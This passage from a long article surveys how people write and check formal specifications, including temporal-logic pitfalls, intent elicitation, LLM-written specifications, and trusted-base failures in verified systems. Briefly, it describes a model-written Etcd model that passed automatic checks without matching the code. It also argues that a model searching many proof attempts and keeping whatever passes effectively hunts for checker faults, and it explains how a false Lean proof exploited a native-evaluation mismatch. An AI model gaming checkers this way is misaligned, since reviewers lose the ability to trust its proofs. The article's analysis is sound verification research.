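The formula holds if at some point the agent charges the card and, from the next state on, never charges it again. This seems right, but it allows more than one charge. Suppose the agent charges £250 in the second state and another £250 in the fourth, then stops. "Eventually" can refer to any state, including the fourth, and the agent never charges the card after that, so the run satisfies the formula. It also keeps the budget rule, because the total is £500.

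The correct formula also excludes earlier charges:

(not charged) until (charged and next (always (not charged)))

The mistake comes from assuming that "eventually" refers to the first charge. Greenman and colleagues found this assumption in four of the researchers' answers, answers from 15 students, and a published robotics paper.

### Knowing what one wants

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what the formula should achieve. Participants knew that blue was supposed to win, or had an English sentence to translate. The travel agent's user also has to decide what the formula should achieve.

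An English sentence can seem precise and still have two meanings. "Blue will turn on" could mean either that a blue light is on now or later, or that it changes from off to on. In the 2021 student survey, 18 answers were correct for a reasonable meaning that Greenman and colleagues hadn't intended. They counted these as errors, so the 47% error rate slightly overstates how often students were wrong. After they reworded some of the questions, the problem appeared only once more.

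They could reword the questions because they knew what they meant, but a user may not have decided what they want. Suppose someone asks for the cheapest trip under £500, and the agent proposes one that saves £60 but involves six hours in an airport at night. The user may never have considered whether saving £60 is worth the wait. They might now add a rule about waiting times, but even a perfect translation of their original request would not have included it, because they hadn't formed the preference yet.

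What people want also depends on the circumstances. Haije (2019), in *Learning Human Intention for Taskable Agents*, gives the example of ordering a drone to watch an area. Police at a city festival and soldiers in combat could give the same order but want the drone to carry it out quite differently.

In a pilot study, Haije asked three people to specify how a simulated drone should carry out a reconnaissance task in various contexts. A separate machine-learning model for each person then learned to predict the constraints that person would set. Models given the context averaged an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 means perfect predictions, and those without it averaged 0.60. The participants' wishes therefore depended on the context, but a simulation with three people is very weak evidence about people in general.

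Haije also points out that people may not know exactly which constraints they want in every situation, and that there can be too many constraints to manage. For example, a traveller's preferences may depend on whether they are bringing a child and whether the trip is for work, and nobody will state a preference for every combination.

Professionals have trouble with requirements too. Hurley and colleagues quote Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, who attributes almost all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than errors in implementing them. This is an expert's judgement about accidents, so it doesn't show how often ordinary specifications are incomplete. Haije's pilot also doesn't show how often people change their minds after seeing a result. Measuring that would take a study that recorded what people wanted, let them use the system, and then asked them again.

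### Whether the results apply outside the experiments

Most of the evidence about checking comes from small, artificial games, which could bias the results in either direction. Formulas for real robots are usually longer, which should make them harder to check. But real users often know their subject. Someone who flies every week might notice immediately that a rule about fares omits baggage, while nobody in these experiments had years of experience with the game. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to checking real robots.

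Some useful rules are also much simpler than the ones people had to check. The formulas in the capture-the-flag test contained 17 to 49 symbols, and those in the later test 43 to 97. "Always (spent ≤ 500)" has one temporal operator and one comparison, so most people could probably understand it after a short explanation. They would have more trouble with a rule about deadlines, such as "the agent pays for or releases each fare within 24 hours, and books no hotel until it has paid for a flight".

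Better training might help. Students on the 2023 specialist course answered the original survey as homework before the follow-up survey, and 92% of their answers were correct. But they were taking a whole course on programs that plan with temporal logic, and most users of a travel agent would not accept that much preparation. A single lecture seems to help much less, since beginners who had one still made errors in 63% of the formulas they wrote.

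The experiments on checking included few experts, so they don't show how well a practising verification engineer would do. The surveys on writing formulas included more experts, and respondents from the research symposium got 34% of their formulas wrong. However, the organisers initially gave them only 15 minutes, and fewer than half said they knew the version of the logic being tested. Siu and colleagues describe an earlier study of computer scientists trained in Z, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

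Participants usually had no tools, whereas a professional could use a solver to generate examples of what a formula allows. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students completed 18 of 21 small Dafny tasks (86%) with help from an AI tool. But the tasks came with tests that passed only if the specification was correct, so the students could tell when they had made a mistake. The travel agent's user has no such tests unless someone has already worked out what the user wants.

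A tool can also miss a mistake that the program and the specification share. Greenman and colleagues note that the user then gets no counterexample. For example, if a programmer forgets baggage fees in both the purchase routine and the definition of "spent", the verifier will report success.

The most encouraging result comes from *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), which presents an interface for asking formal questions about how an agent drives among other cars. Users specify how a scene should start and end, and any constraint on what happens in between. People with no training in logic could generally construct these questions and understand the results, so a good interface may make temporal logic much easier to use. However, some participants didn't understand the constraints and ignored them. The task was also easier than validation in one important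 way, because participants only had to describe the scenes they wanted to see, not decide whether every scene a formula allows would be acceptable.

Good ratings from users aren't enough to show that they can check a specification. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language for C programs rated how well machine-written specifications helped them understand programs and captured the intended behaviour. They rated these specifications about as highly as the reference ones. But the students didn't have to find faults, and the experts in the capture-the-flag experiment were just as confident about their wrong answers as about their right ones.

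Language models can now do much of the work of translating requests into formulas, but users still have to check the results. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that people without training struggle to tell whether a generated formula matches their request. It proposes that the model explain each part of the formula, and also discusses software that draws the formula as a timeline. The explanations may help less than hoped, because plain English didn't improve accuracy in the capture-the-flag experiment. A model that mistranslates a request could also write an explanation that matches the request instead of the formula, which would make the mistake harder to notice.

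Hurley and colleagues suggest two other approaches but have not tested either. One is to recruit people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers and forensic accountants. The other is to have software search for runs that only just satisfy a formula and show them to the user. In the game, the search could find a run in which blue passes three squares from a red player, where the formula requires a distance of more than two. It might miss the run that reaches the goal at step 31, because a formula with no deadline can't be used to measure how close a run is to being late.

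## Deriving specifications from requests, examples and answers

People can often judge an example correctly even when they misjudge a formula. Several methods therefore let users describe what they want in ordinary language, demonstrate it, or answer questions about particular cases, and then use software to derive the formal rule.

Lahiri illustrates the problem with a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4], or remove every number that occurs more than once and return [1,3,4]. Language models typically write the first version. If two websites sell the same flight and the travel agent uses the second version to remove duplicate offers, it deletes both offers and the user never sees the flight.

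A single example is enough to choose between the two readings if they disagree on it. If the user wants [1,2,3,2,4] to become [1,3,4], the first reading is wrong. Both readings leave [1,2,3] unchanged, so asking about that list would not help to choose between them.

Lahiri writes the second reading as a rule with two parts:

- Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list.
- Every number that occurs exactly once in the original list is in the result.

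The result [1,2,3,4] breaks the first part, because 2 occurs twice in the original list.

### How TiCoder chooses its questions

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a tool that searches for such examples automatically. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

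1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of candidate tests. Each test pairs an input with an output, such as "[1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,2,3,4]".
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
4. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the test is right.
5. If the user answers yes, TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test. If the user answers no, it discards the programs that pass.
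6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until it reaches a limit or runs out of tests. The user then gets the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs.

TiCoder scores how evenly a test splits the programs by dividing the smaller of the two groups, those that pass and those that fail, by the larger. Suppose six of ten programs keep one copy of each number and four remove repeated numbers entirely. The test above scores 4/6, or about 0.67. The test "[1,2,3] gives [1,2,3]" scores 0/10, because every program passes it. TiCoder therefore asks about the first test, and a "no" eliminates six programs. An even split is best because TiCoder can then discard half the programs whatever the answer.

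Users can also answer "undefined" if the program isn't meant to handle an input. In one case from Fakhoury and colleagues, a test gave an empty list to a function that divides by the list's length. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The score used to rank tests ignores crashes, so this test got 8/11, or about 0.73, the highest of all. But the right answer was "undefined", which doesn't eliminate any programs.

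In a second version of TiCoder, users who reject a test can supply the right output. This can eliminate more programs but requires more from the user.

### The study of 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues tested both versions with 15 programmers. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but the study lists nine as academics. Each participant completed three tasks, using a different assistant for each, so every success rate below is based on about 15 answers. Each task had four faulty programs from a language model and one correct program from a benchmark, and participants had to identify the correct program or report that there was none. One assistant displayed all five programs. The other two first asked the participant about two tests and removed the programs that conflicted with the participant's answers.

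| Assistant | Correct judgements | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Asks whether tests are right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Asks for the right outputs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% and both reductions in mental load were statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not.

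Some of the improvement came from having fewer programs to choose from. Correct answers to the two questions left only three or four of the five, so a random choice would be right 25–33% of the time instead of 20%. That increase is far too small to explain the 84%. A more serious limitation is that the researchers selected the tasks and made sure that the tests would expose one or two faulty programs. They also explained what each program was supposed to do, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted.

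The participants' mistakes show why the form of the question matters. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1,2,4,6], the answer is 0. Everyone who was asked whether 0 was right agreed, but half of the people who had to supply the output answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had suggested it. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so the researchers consider it essential that users can skip a question.

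### Scoring a specification

A few approved tests cover only a few inputs, but a proof needs a specification that covers every input. Whether a person or a language model writes the specification, it must be checked for *soundness* (it accepts correct behaviour) and *completeness* (it rejects wrong behaviour). Both checks are necessary because a specification can be sound by accepting everything or complete by rejecting everything.

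*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) estimates both without a program, using a set of tests that each pair an input with the correct output.

- The specification is sound on the tests if it accepts the right output for every input.
- To estimate completeness, Lahiri's tool alters the outputs and calculates the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

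The tool creates up to five altered outputs per test. It swaps true and false, raises or lowers a number by a random amount, changes a character in text, or removes or inserts a list element. The Dafny verifier then checks whether the specification accepts each altered output.

One of the specifications came from GPT-4, for the task of finding the elements that two lists have in common. It had two conditions:

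- If a number is in the result, then it is in both lists.
- No number occurs twice in the result.

Expert reviewers had rated this specification strong. For the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], it accepts the right result, [4,5], and rejects [6], because 6 is only in the first list. But it also accepts [4] and [5], and Lahiri's tool gave it a completeness score of only 0.6. Even the empty list passes, because it has no numbers that could break either condition. A program that always returned an empty list could therefore be proved to meet the specification. Meeting a rule trivially like this is called *vacuous satisfaction*.

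Lahiri corrects the specification by making the implication two-way, so that a number is in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists. The empty list now fails because 4 is in both lists but not in the result. Both [4,5] and [5,4] pass, which is correct because the request didn't specify an order.

Lahiri found at least two more specifications that reviewers had wrongly rated strong. One was for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that the result be at least as large as every difference. So for [2,5,9], where the right answer is 7, it would also accept 1,000.

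The method depends on good tests. Three specifications failed the soundness check because someone had copied a test incorrectly, for example by giving the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. The tool could check only 64 of the 153 specifications. Its simple method of reading Dafny files failed on some of the others, and some were hard for the verifier to apply to particular values. To confirm that 97 is prime, for instance, the verifier has to consider every smaller number that might divide it.

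The altered outputs also have to include the mistakes that matter. For the list [1,2,3,2,4], Lahiri's rule for "remove duplicates" accepts [1,1,3,4] as well as the correct output, [1,3,4], because each number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list and none that should be there is missing. A program that adds a duplicate can therefore meet the rule. Inserting a random number into the correct output would reveal this gap only if the number happened to be 1, 3 or 4. A third condition, that no number occurs twice in the result, would close the gap.

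### Language models that translate requests into rules

Language models often write rules that are correct but incomplete. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) tested five models on 420 functions from 121 open-source projects. The models wrote *postconditions*, rules about what must be true after a function has run. A set of postconditions counted as correct if the real function never broke it during the project's tests. Each function also had faulty versions, more than 20 on average, and a correct set counted as complete if it rejected all of them.

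On the first attempt, GPT-5's postconditions were correct in 48% of cases but complete in only 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's were correct in 63% and complete in 21%. These averages combine postconditions written from the code, from a description, and from both. The functions were longer than typical benchmark problems, and length made a large difference. Given only the code, Claude wrote complete postconditions for 39% of functions with fewer than 20 lines, but for only 8% of those with 40 or more.

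Zhang and Zhai examined 50 incorrect sets of postconditions. In 54% of them, the model had misused the specification language, and in 34% it had added a requirement that neither the code nor the description supported. A short grammar guide raised Claude's rate of correct postconditions to 81%, but its rate of complete ones only to 28%. In 78% of the incomplete cases they examined, the postconditions didn't specify the function's return value fully enough. *Spec-Harness* (2026) applies the same two measures to preconditions as well as postconditions. Preconditions are rules about what must be true before a function runs. If one is too strict, the program doesn't have to handle some cases that the user cares about.

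Translation into temporal logic has similar problems. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* reports on six models that each translated 15 requirements five times. First-attempt success rates ranged from 100% for the easiest requirements to 17% for the hardest. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), models did worse on larger formulas and on those with more deeply nested temporal operators. Request length was a less consistent predictor of performance, so even a short request can be hard to translate.

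Models can also translate requests into Lean. *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 189 tasks in VERINA. The table compares the three sets of results.

| Study | What the models wrote | Correct at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhai | Postconditions for Python and Java functions | 48% (GPT-5) and 63% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* | Temporal-logic formulas | About 75%, averaged over six models |
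| Allaham and colleagues | Lean preconditions and postconditions | 59–64%, depending on the model |

The tasks and scoring differ too much to rank the languages. For example, the Lean score requires both soundness and completeness, while the first row shows only correctness. Some of the errors may also be reasonable readings of an unclear request. *LTLGuard* (2026) lists ambiguous requirements for which a model's formula differed from the expected one.

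For 12 of the 15 temporal-logic requirements, all six models produced a correct formula at least once in five attempts, but someone has to recognise it. For the hardest requirement, only two of the models produced a correct formula.

Incomplete rules can still help find bugs. According to Lahiri, postconditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a large collection of real bugs from Java projects. Translation can also achieve much more when the source is far more detailed than a traveller's two-line request. The system 3DGen turned published standards for 20 network formats into formal descriptions, from which another tool generated programs that provably read those formats correctly.

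### Learning a rule from demonstrations

Users can also show a system what they want. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) describes a robot that assigns a probability to each of many temporal-logic rules. The rules specify what must never happen, what must eventually happen, and what must happen before something else.

Many rules will fit any given demonstration. Shah and colleagues' method favours the most restrictive of these, because a demonstration is unlikely to satisfy many clauses by accident. A rule with *n* clauses gets a weight proportional to 2ⁿ if the demonstration satisfies it, and a weight close to zero if the demonstration breaks it.

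Suppose a user shows the travel agent how to book three trips, and each time books the flight before the hotel. Two of the possible rules are:

- *Rule A.* Eventually book a flight, and eventually book a hotel.
- *Rule B.* Do both of these, and don't book a hotel until the flight is booked.

Rule A has two clauses and rule B has three, so each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of B by 2³/2² = 2. If the rules start out equally likely, B is eight times as likely as A after three trips. But the user may have booked the flights first by chance. In that case, an agent that follows B will pass up a cheap room that is about to sell out, because it has inferred a restriction the user never intended.

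More demonstrations of the same kind make this worse, since each one doubles the odds. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, learners given only demonstrations tended to become confident in rules that were not very similar to the true one. Shah and Shah's *Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks* reports that when people demonstrated setting a dinner table, the true rule was among the five most likely after 30 demonstrations and ranked first after all 71.

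Shah and colleagues' remedy is for the robot to perform a run and ask whether it was acceptable. The robot chooses the run whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 50%. In the travel example, both rules allow the agent to book the flight first, and both forbid it to leave out the hotel, so neither run would help distinguish the rules. Booking the hotel first satisfies A but not B, so the probability that the user will accept it is 1/9, or about 11%. The agent should therefore ask about that run. The user's answer practically rules out B if it is "yes" and A if it is "no".

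The researchers tested this with 27 people who taught a robot to set a table with up to five objects. Each person gave two demonstrations and then judged three runs the robot had chosen. Afterwards, every robot set the table correctly in all three test runs. But the rule the robot rated most likely was exactly right for only 16 of the 27 people. In the version of the task where the knife and fork were optional, it was right for two out of six. A robot can therefore behave correctly in a few tests while its inferred rule is wrong, and a proof that it follows that rule would then not guarantee the behaviour the person wanted.

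The method also assumes that users never misjudge a run. This was reasonable for a small table-setting task, since the researchers had told participants which arrangements were acceptable.

### Whether a few questions are enough

Lahiri points out that only the user can determine whether a specification is right, because only the user knows what they intended. Software can detect that a rule accepts the empty list, but it can't determine which meaning of "remove duplicates" the user intended.

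One reply is that users don't have to read the specification if they can answer a few well-chosen questions. In principle, ten questions could reduce about 1,000 candidate specifications to one, because a question that divides the candidates evenly eliminates half of them. However, if a user answers each question correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability of getting all ten right is only about 35%. With five questions it is 59%.

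Fakhoury and colleagues estimated the best case by having a correct reference program answer the questions in place of a user. On one set of 427 short Python problems, GPT-4 solved 67% without questions, 82% after one yes-or-no question, and 84% after five. Even with perfect answers, five questions eliminated only about half of the failures. Most of the remaining failures were on the 13% of problems for which none of the 100 programs GPT-4 had written was correct, so no question could have led to a correct one. On the other problems, the questions removed most of the errors. These results are from 2024, and newer models would probably start from a higher success rate.

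Allaham and colleagues found much less benefit. In their experiment, a language model could ask up to three or ten questions before another model call wrote the Lean specification. A third model call, which could see the reference specification, simulated the developer and answered the questions. Depending on the models and the number of questions, the success rate changed by between −4.2 and +6.3 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically conclusive. Allowing ten questions instead of three never increased the total number of correct specifications.

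The form of the answers may explain part of the difference. TiCoder's users approve or reject an example, and software can immediately run every program on it. Allaham and colleagues' simulated developer answered in prose, which the models then had to turn into a longer description and translate into Lean. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could ask up to ten questions, the number of its specifications that Lean could process fell from 162 to 145, while the share of those that were correct rose from 70% to 73%. The answers may have contained useful information that the model failed to carry into the specifications. Real users would probably answer less precisely than a simulated developer that can look up the solution.

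Clarifying questions might also make users too trusting. *Is That Clear?* (2026) hypothesises that people who answer them may come to believe that the model has understood them, and so rely more on its answer. This extra reliance would be a problem if the questions had missed something important.

TiCoder is especially likely to miss a mistake that all of its candidate programs share. Suppose the travel agent has £200 left and finds a £180 flight with a £40 baggage fee. If only some candidates count the fee, those candidates will reject the ticket and the others will buy it, and TiCoder can ask the user about this case. If every candidate ignores the fee, they all buy the ticket, and the ranking won't prompt TiCoder to ask. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that one of them counts the fee, but Lahiri notes that this becomes expensive for larger programs.

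## What a proof takes for granted

The proof of the budget rule treated "spent" and "price" as whole numbers of any size, but many programs store each number in a fixed amount of memory. If the purchase routine uses 16 bits for each number, the largest it can hold is 65,535, and adding 1 to that gives 0, as on a car's mileage counter. Suppose the agent has spent £430 and a faulty offer lists a flight at £65,200. The real sum is 65,630, but the program gets 65,630 − 65,536 = 94. Since 94 ≤ 500, the test passes and the agent pays £65,200.

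The induction is correct for a program whose additions never wrap round, but additions in the program the agent ran can wrap. A proof's *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the proof to apply to the running system. The table lists its main parts, starting with the one closest to the proof.

| Part | What it does | What a fault does to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Accepts or rejects each step | The theorem may be false |
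| Tools that run the checker | Start the checker and report its verdict | People may think a program passed when it didn't |
| Model of the program | Expresses the code in logic | The theorem is true of a different program |
| Compiler | Translates the code into machine instructions | The code has the property, but the instructions may not |
| Runtime and libraries | Supply memory, text handling and file access | Correct code may receive wrong data or overwrite other data |
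| Operating system and hardware | Carry out the instructions | The instructions may have effects that the proof left out |
| Unverified code around the proved part | Reads input, sends messages, saves files | The proved part may receive input that the proof ruled out, or the whole program may crash |

The specification belongs to the trusted base too, since a checker can't tell whether it is the right one.

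How much a fault matters depends on the property being proved. Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle pointed out on a security mailing list that formal proofs were no defence against Spectre and Meltdown, because processors didn't work as people's models assumed. To save time, a processor starts on instructions before it knows whether the program will need them. It discards the results of wrong guesses, but the discarded work leaves traces in fast memory that another program can detect. A proof of the budget rule would still hold, because the sums are still correct, but a proof that the agent never reveals the user's card number might not, because the traces could expose it.

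The model of the program has become a weaker point now that language models sometimes write it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which Claude had to model Etcd, a widely used distributed database. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the appendix of a well-known research paper. Its model passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. When the leading language models wrote such models of real systems, the results scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in drawing attention to such failures.

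### The lean-zip case

AI agents wrote lean-zip, the Lean compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The theorem covers every compression level and every input shorter than 1024³ bytes (about 1.07 billion).

The theorem doesn't cover a two-gigabyte video, although the program may handle one correctly. It also doesn't cover decompressing a file that another program produced or that an attacker wrote by hand. And it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original, so two functions that just copied their input would satisfy it.

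*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a programmer's attempt to break the library in April 2026. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the AI agent doing the testing, wouldn't give up early on learning that the code was verified. Claude then used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. Claude also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib, the standard C library for this job.

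None of this turned up a memory fault in the verified code. There were two bugs elsewhere.

The more serious one was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code, written in C++, that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes of memory. On a 64-bit computer this sum wraps round at 2⁶⁴, just as the sum in the purchase routine wrapped round at 65,536. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

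24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23.

The runtime reserves 23 bytes, but the next step still uses the original *n* as its limit, so it can write past the reserved space and over data belonging to other parts of the program. The theorem's size condition doesn't prevent this, because it limits the data given to the compressor, while *n* came from the header of an archive. Lean's developers fixed the fault within days. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026), they also added checks so that any similar overflow crashes the program instead of silently corrupting memory.

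The second bug was in lean-zip itself, in the part that reads ZIP archives. An archive's header lists the size of each file inside. If a listed size was several exabytes, the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the listed size with the size of the archive. Nobody had proved any theorems about lean-zip's archive reader. Specifying and proving that comparison would also have stopped the reader from triggering the first bug by passing such sizes to the runtime.

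The 106 million runs without a memory fault mostly tested something other than the theorem. The fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, which Lean's language rules largely prevent whether or not anyone proves that decompressing compressed data returns the original. A decompressor that returned the wrong text without an error could have passed many of these runs.

### Bugs in a verified compiler

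John Regehr (2026) said the lean-zip post reminded him of his own "very similar experience" about 15 years earlier with CompCert, a C compiler whose developers had proved much of it correct. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), which Regehr co-wrote, describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Regehr and his colleagues compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

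Yang and colleagues found bugs in parts of CompCert that its proof took for granted. In C, "1 && x" is always 0 or 1, so the test −1 ≤ (1 && x) should always be true, but CompCert's compiled code evaluated it as false. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which translates C into the simpler form that the proof starts from. Two more came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a certain number in an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce instructions that the processor cannot represent. The assembler, which runs next, rejected them, so these two bugs did not silently produce wrong code. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes.

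Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, although Csmith was designed to find bugs in these stages and had found them in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, CompCert's developers had extended the proof to some of the faulty front-end code, and in about six years of processor time, testing had found no program that the new version compiled wrongly. This is much stronger evidence for the proof than the lean-zip test, because Yang and colleagues compared outputs instead of only watching for crashes.

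### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These research systems keep copies of data on several computers, and each system has a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
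|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the solver had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A server that could carry out the same request twice still passed |

The bug in the build tool was alarming because it could make any program pass, including one that asserted something false. When the solver crashed, the verifier printed two messages, one giving the number of errors and one reporting the crash. The build tool read only the number of errors, which was zero, so it passed the program. The solver was likely to crash because the developers had packaged it with incompatible library files.

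One of the specification bugs concerned duplicate messages. A network sometimes delivers the same message twice, so a server needs to recognise duplicates. IronFleet's server did, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this feature off, and the verifier still accepted the program. If a travel agent sent the altered server the message "pay £150 for the hotel", the user could pay twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't regard it as a bug, because they understood the property in question differently.

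None of the bugs were in the three systems' core protocols, which the proofs covered, but at least one proved property still failed when its system ran. Chapar's developers had proved *causal consistency*, which means roughly that anyone who can see a reply can also see the message it answers. The proof assumed a reliable network, but the servers used a network service that can lose or repeat messages. Fonseca and colleagues produced a run in which a repeated message overwrote newer data and broke the property. The theorem was still true because it covered only reliable networks.

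One of Verdi's crashes happened inside a function that a tool had generated from verified code. The function calls itself once for each missing log entry, so it ran out of memory for tracking the calls when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's return value but not its memory use.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were larger and had far more users. Still, all four had protocol bugs, while the verified systems had none.

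### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The build tool reported a verdict that the solver had never returned. A false axiom can also make Lean accept a false theorem. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a few lines of code that Lean 4.33.1 marked with its usual blue ticks.

Lean has two versions of many text functions. The Lean Language Reference's *Strings* explains that a logical model defines what each operation means, while compiled programs use a faster implementation. The two should always agree, but Trail of Bits found that they differed for a function that extracts part of a text. Given a request for one byte at an extremely high position, past the end of the text, the logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original.

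A Lean proof can work out a result from the definition, or it can use *native evaluation*, which runs the compiled code and takes the answer on trust. Native evaluation is faster for large calculations. The false proof used both:

1. By the definition, the piece is empty.
2. By native evaluation, the same piece is "a truly marvelous proof".
3. So the empty text equals a text with words in it. Call this equation E.
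4. Since E now has a proof, "E or Fermat's Last Theorem" is true. But Lean can also prove that E is false, so Fermat's Last Theorem must be true.

The last step works for any statement at all.

Trail of Bits stresses that Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each proof step, was not at fault. The kernel checks whether a conclusion follows from the axioms, and here the conclusion did follow, but one of the axioms was false. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that each result from native evaluation now enters the proof as its own axiom, so a command that lists a theorem's axioms will show it. For the false proof, the list contained Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth with "native_decide" in its name. Claude's genuine formalisation of the theorem depends only on the standard three.

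This wasn't the first such mismatch. Irving (2025), in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, derived a contradiction from a number that came out as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 by the definition and as 1 in compiled code. Lean's developers fixed that mismatch by the next day. For the text function, they fixed the memory problem within about three hours of Trail of Bits' report and the mismatch within five days.

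### When the checker is wrong

Listing axioms may not help if the kernel has a bug, and Lean's kernel had one in July 2026. Ramana Kumar had published a "disproof", made with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain data types whose definitions refer to themselves. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers published a fix within an hour.

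The proof assistant Rocq had a kernel bug that was even harder to notice. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a proof of a contradiction that uses no axioms, so Rocq's command for listing assumptions shows none.

How thoroughly someone should check a proof depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second category. It describes four levels of checking:

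1. *Look for the blue ticks.* They show that the kernel accepted a proof of this theorem, but an earlier theorem it relies on may have a gap.
2. *List the axioms.* This reveals such gaps and any non-standard axioms.
3. *Replay the stored proofs through the kernel.* This catches theorems that some code added to Lean's records without a check.
4. *Use the tool comparator.* It builds the proof in an isolated environment, checks it with Lean's kernel, an independently written checker or both, and confirms that the theorem matches a statement the user wrote separately.

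Even at the fourth level, the user has to assume that Lean's logic is consistent, that comparator and its isolation work, that the checkers don't all share a bug, and that the statement is the right one.

### How often the proved part failed

| Investigation | Bugs found in the proved part | Where the other bugs were |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2011 | None | Front end, processor model and a few crashes |
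| Three distributed systems, 2017 | None in the protocols | Connecting code, tools and specifications |
| lean-zip, 2026 | None | Runtime and archive reader |

Fonseca and colleagues attribute this pattern to the number of mistakes a failure requires. A single programming mistake is enough to break unverified code. Verified code breaks a proven property only if the specification or the verifier also contains a mistake that hides the programming mistake, and two independent errors will rarely match in this way.

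This argument is weaker when a language model searches for the proof. A proof of a false statement can pass only if the checker or an assumption is faulty. A model that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever passes is therefore also searching for faults, even if nobody intended it to. People who rely on such proofs have more reason to use a second checker than people who wrote their proofs by hand.

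The table also covers only three investigations, and "the proved part" isn't always easy to identify. Verdi's crash in generated code could count as inside or outside that part. Two companies are arguing over a similar boundary. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) follows up its report of five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's cryptographic libraries, and quotes Cryspen's reply that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Neither claim is much use to a customer who doesn't know which functions Cryspen verified, and for which properties.

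### Making the trusted base smaller

The most direct remedy is to prove more of the surrounding code. CompCert's developers did this after the Csmith reports. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three distributed systems, had no bugs in its connecting code. Engineers can also avoid having to trust the compiler by proving properties of the machine instructions, but they then need an accurate model of the processor.

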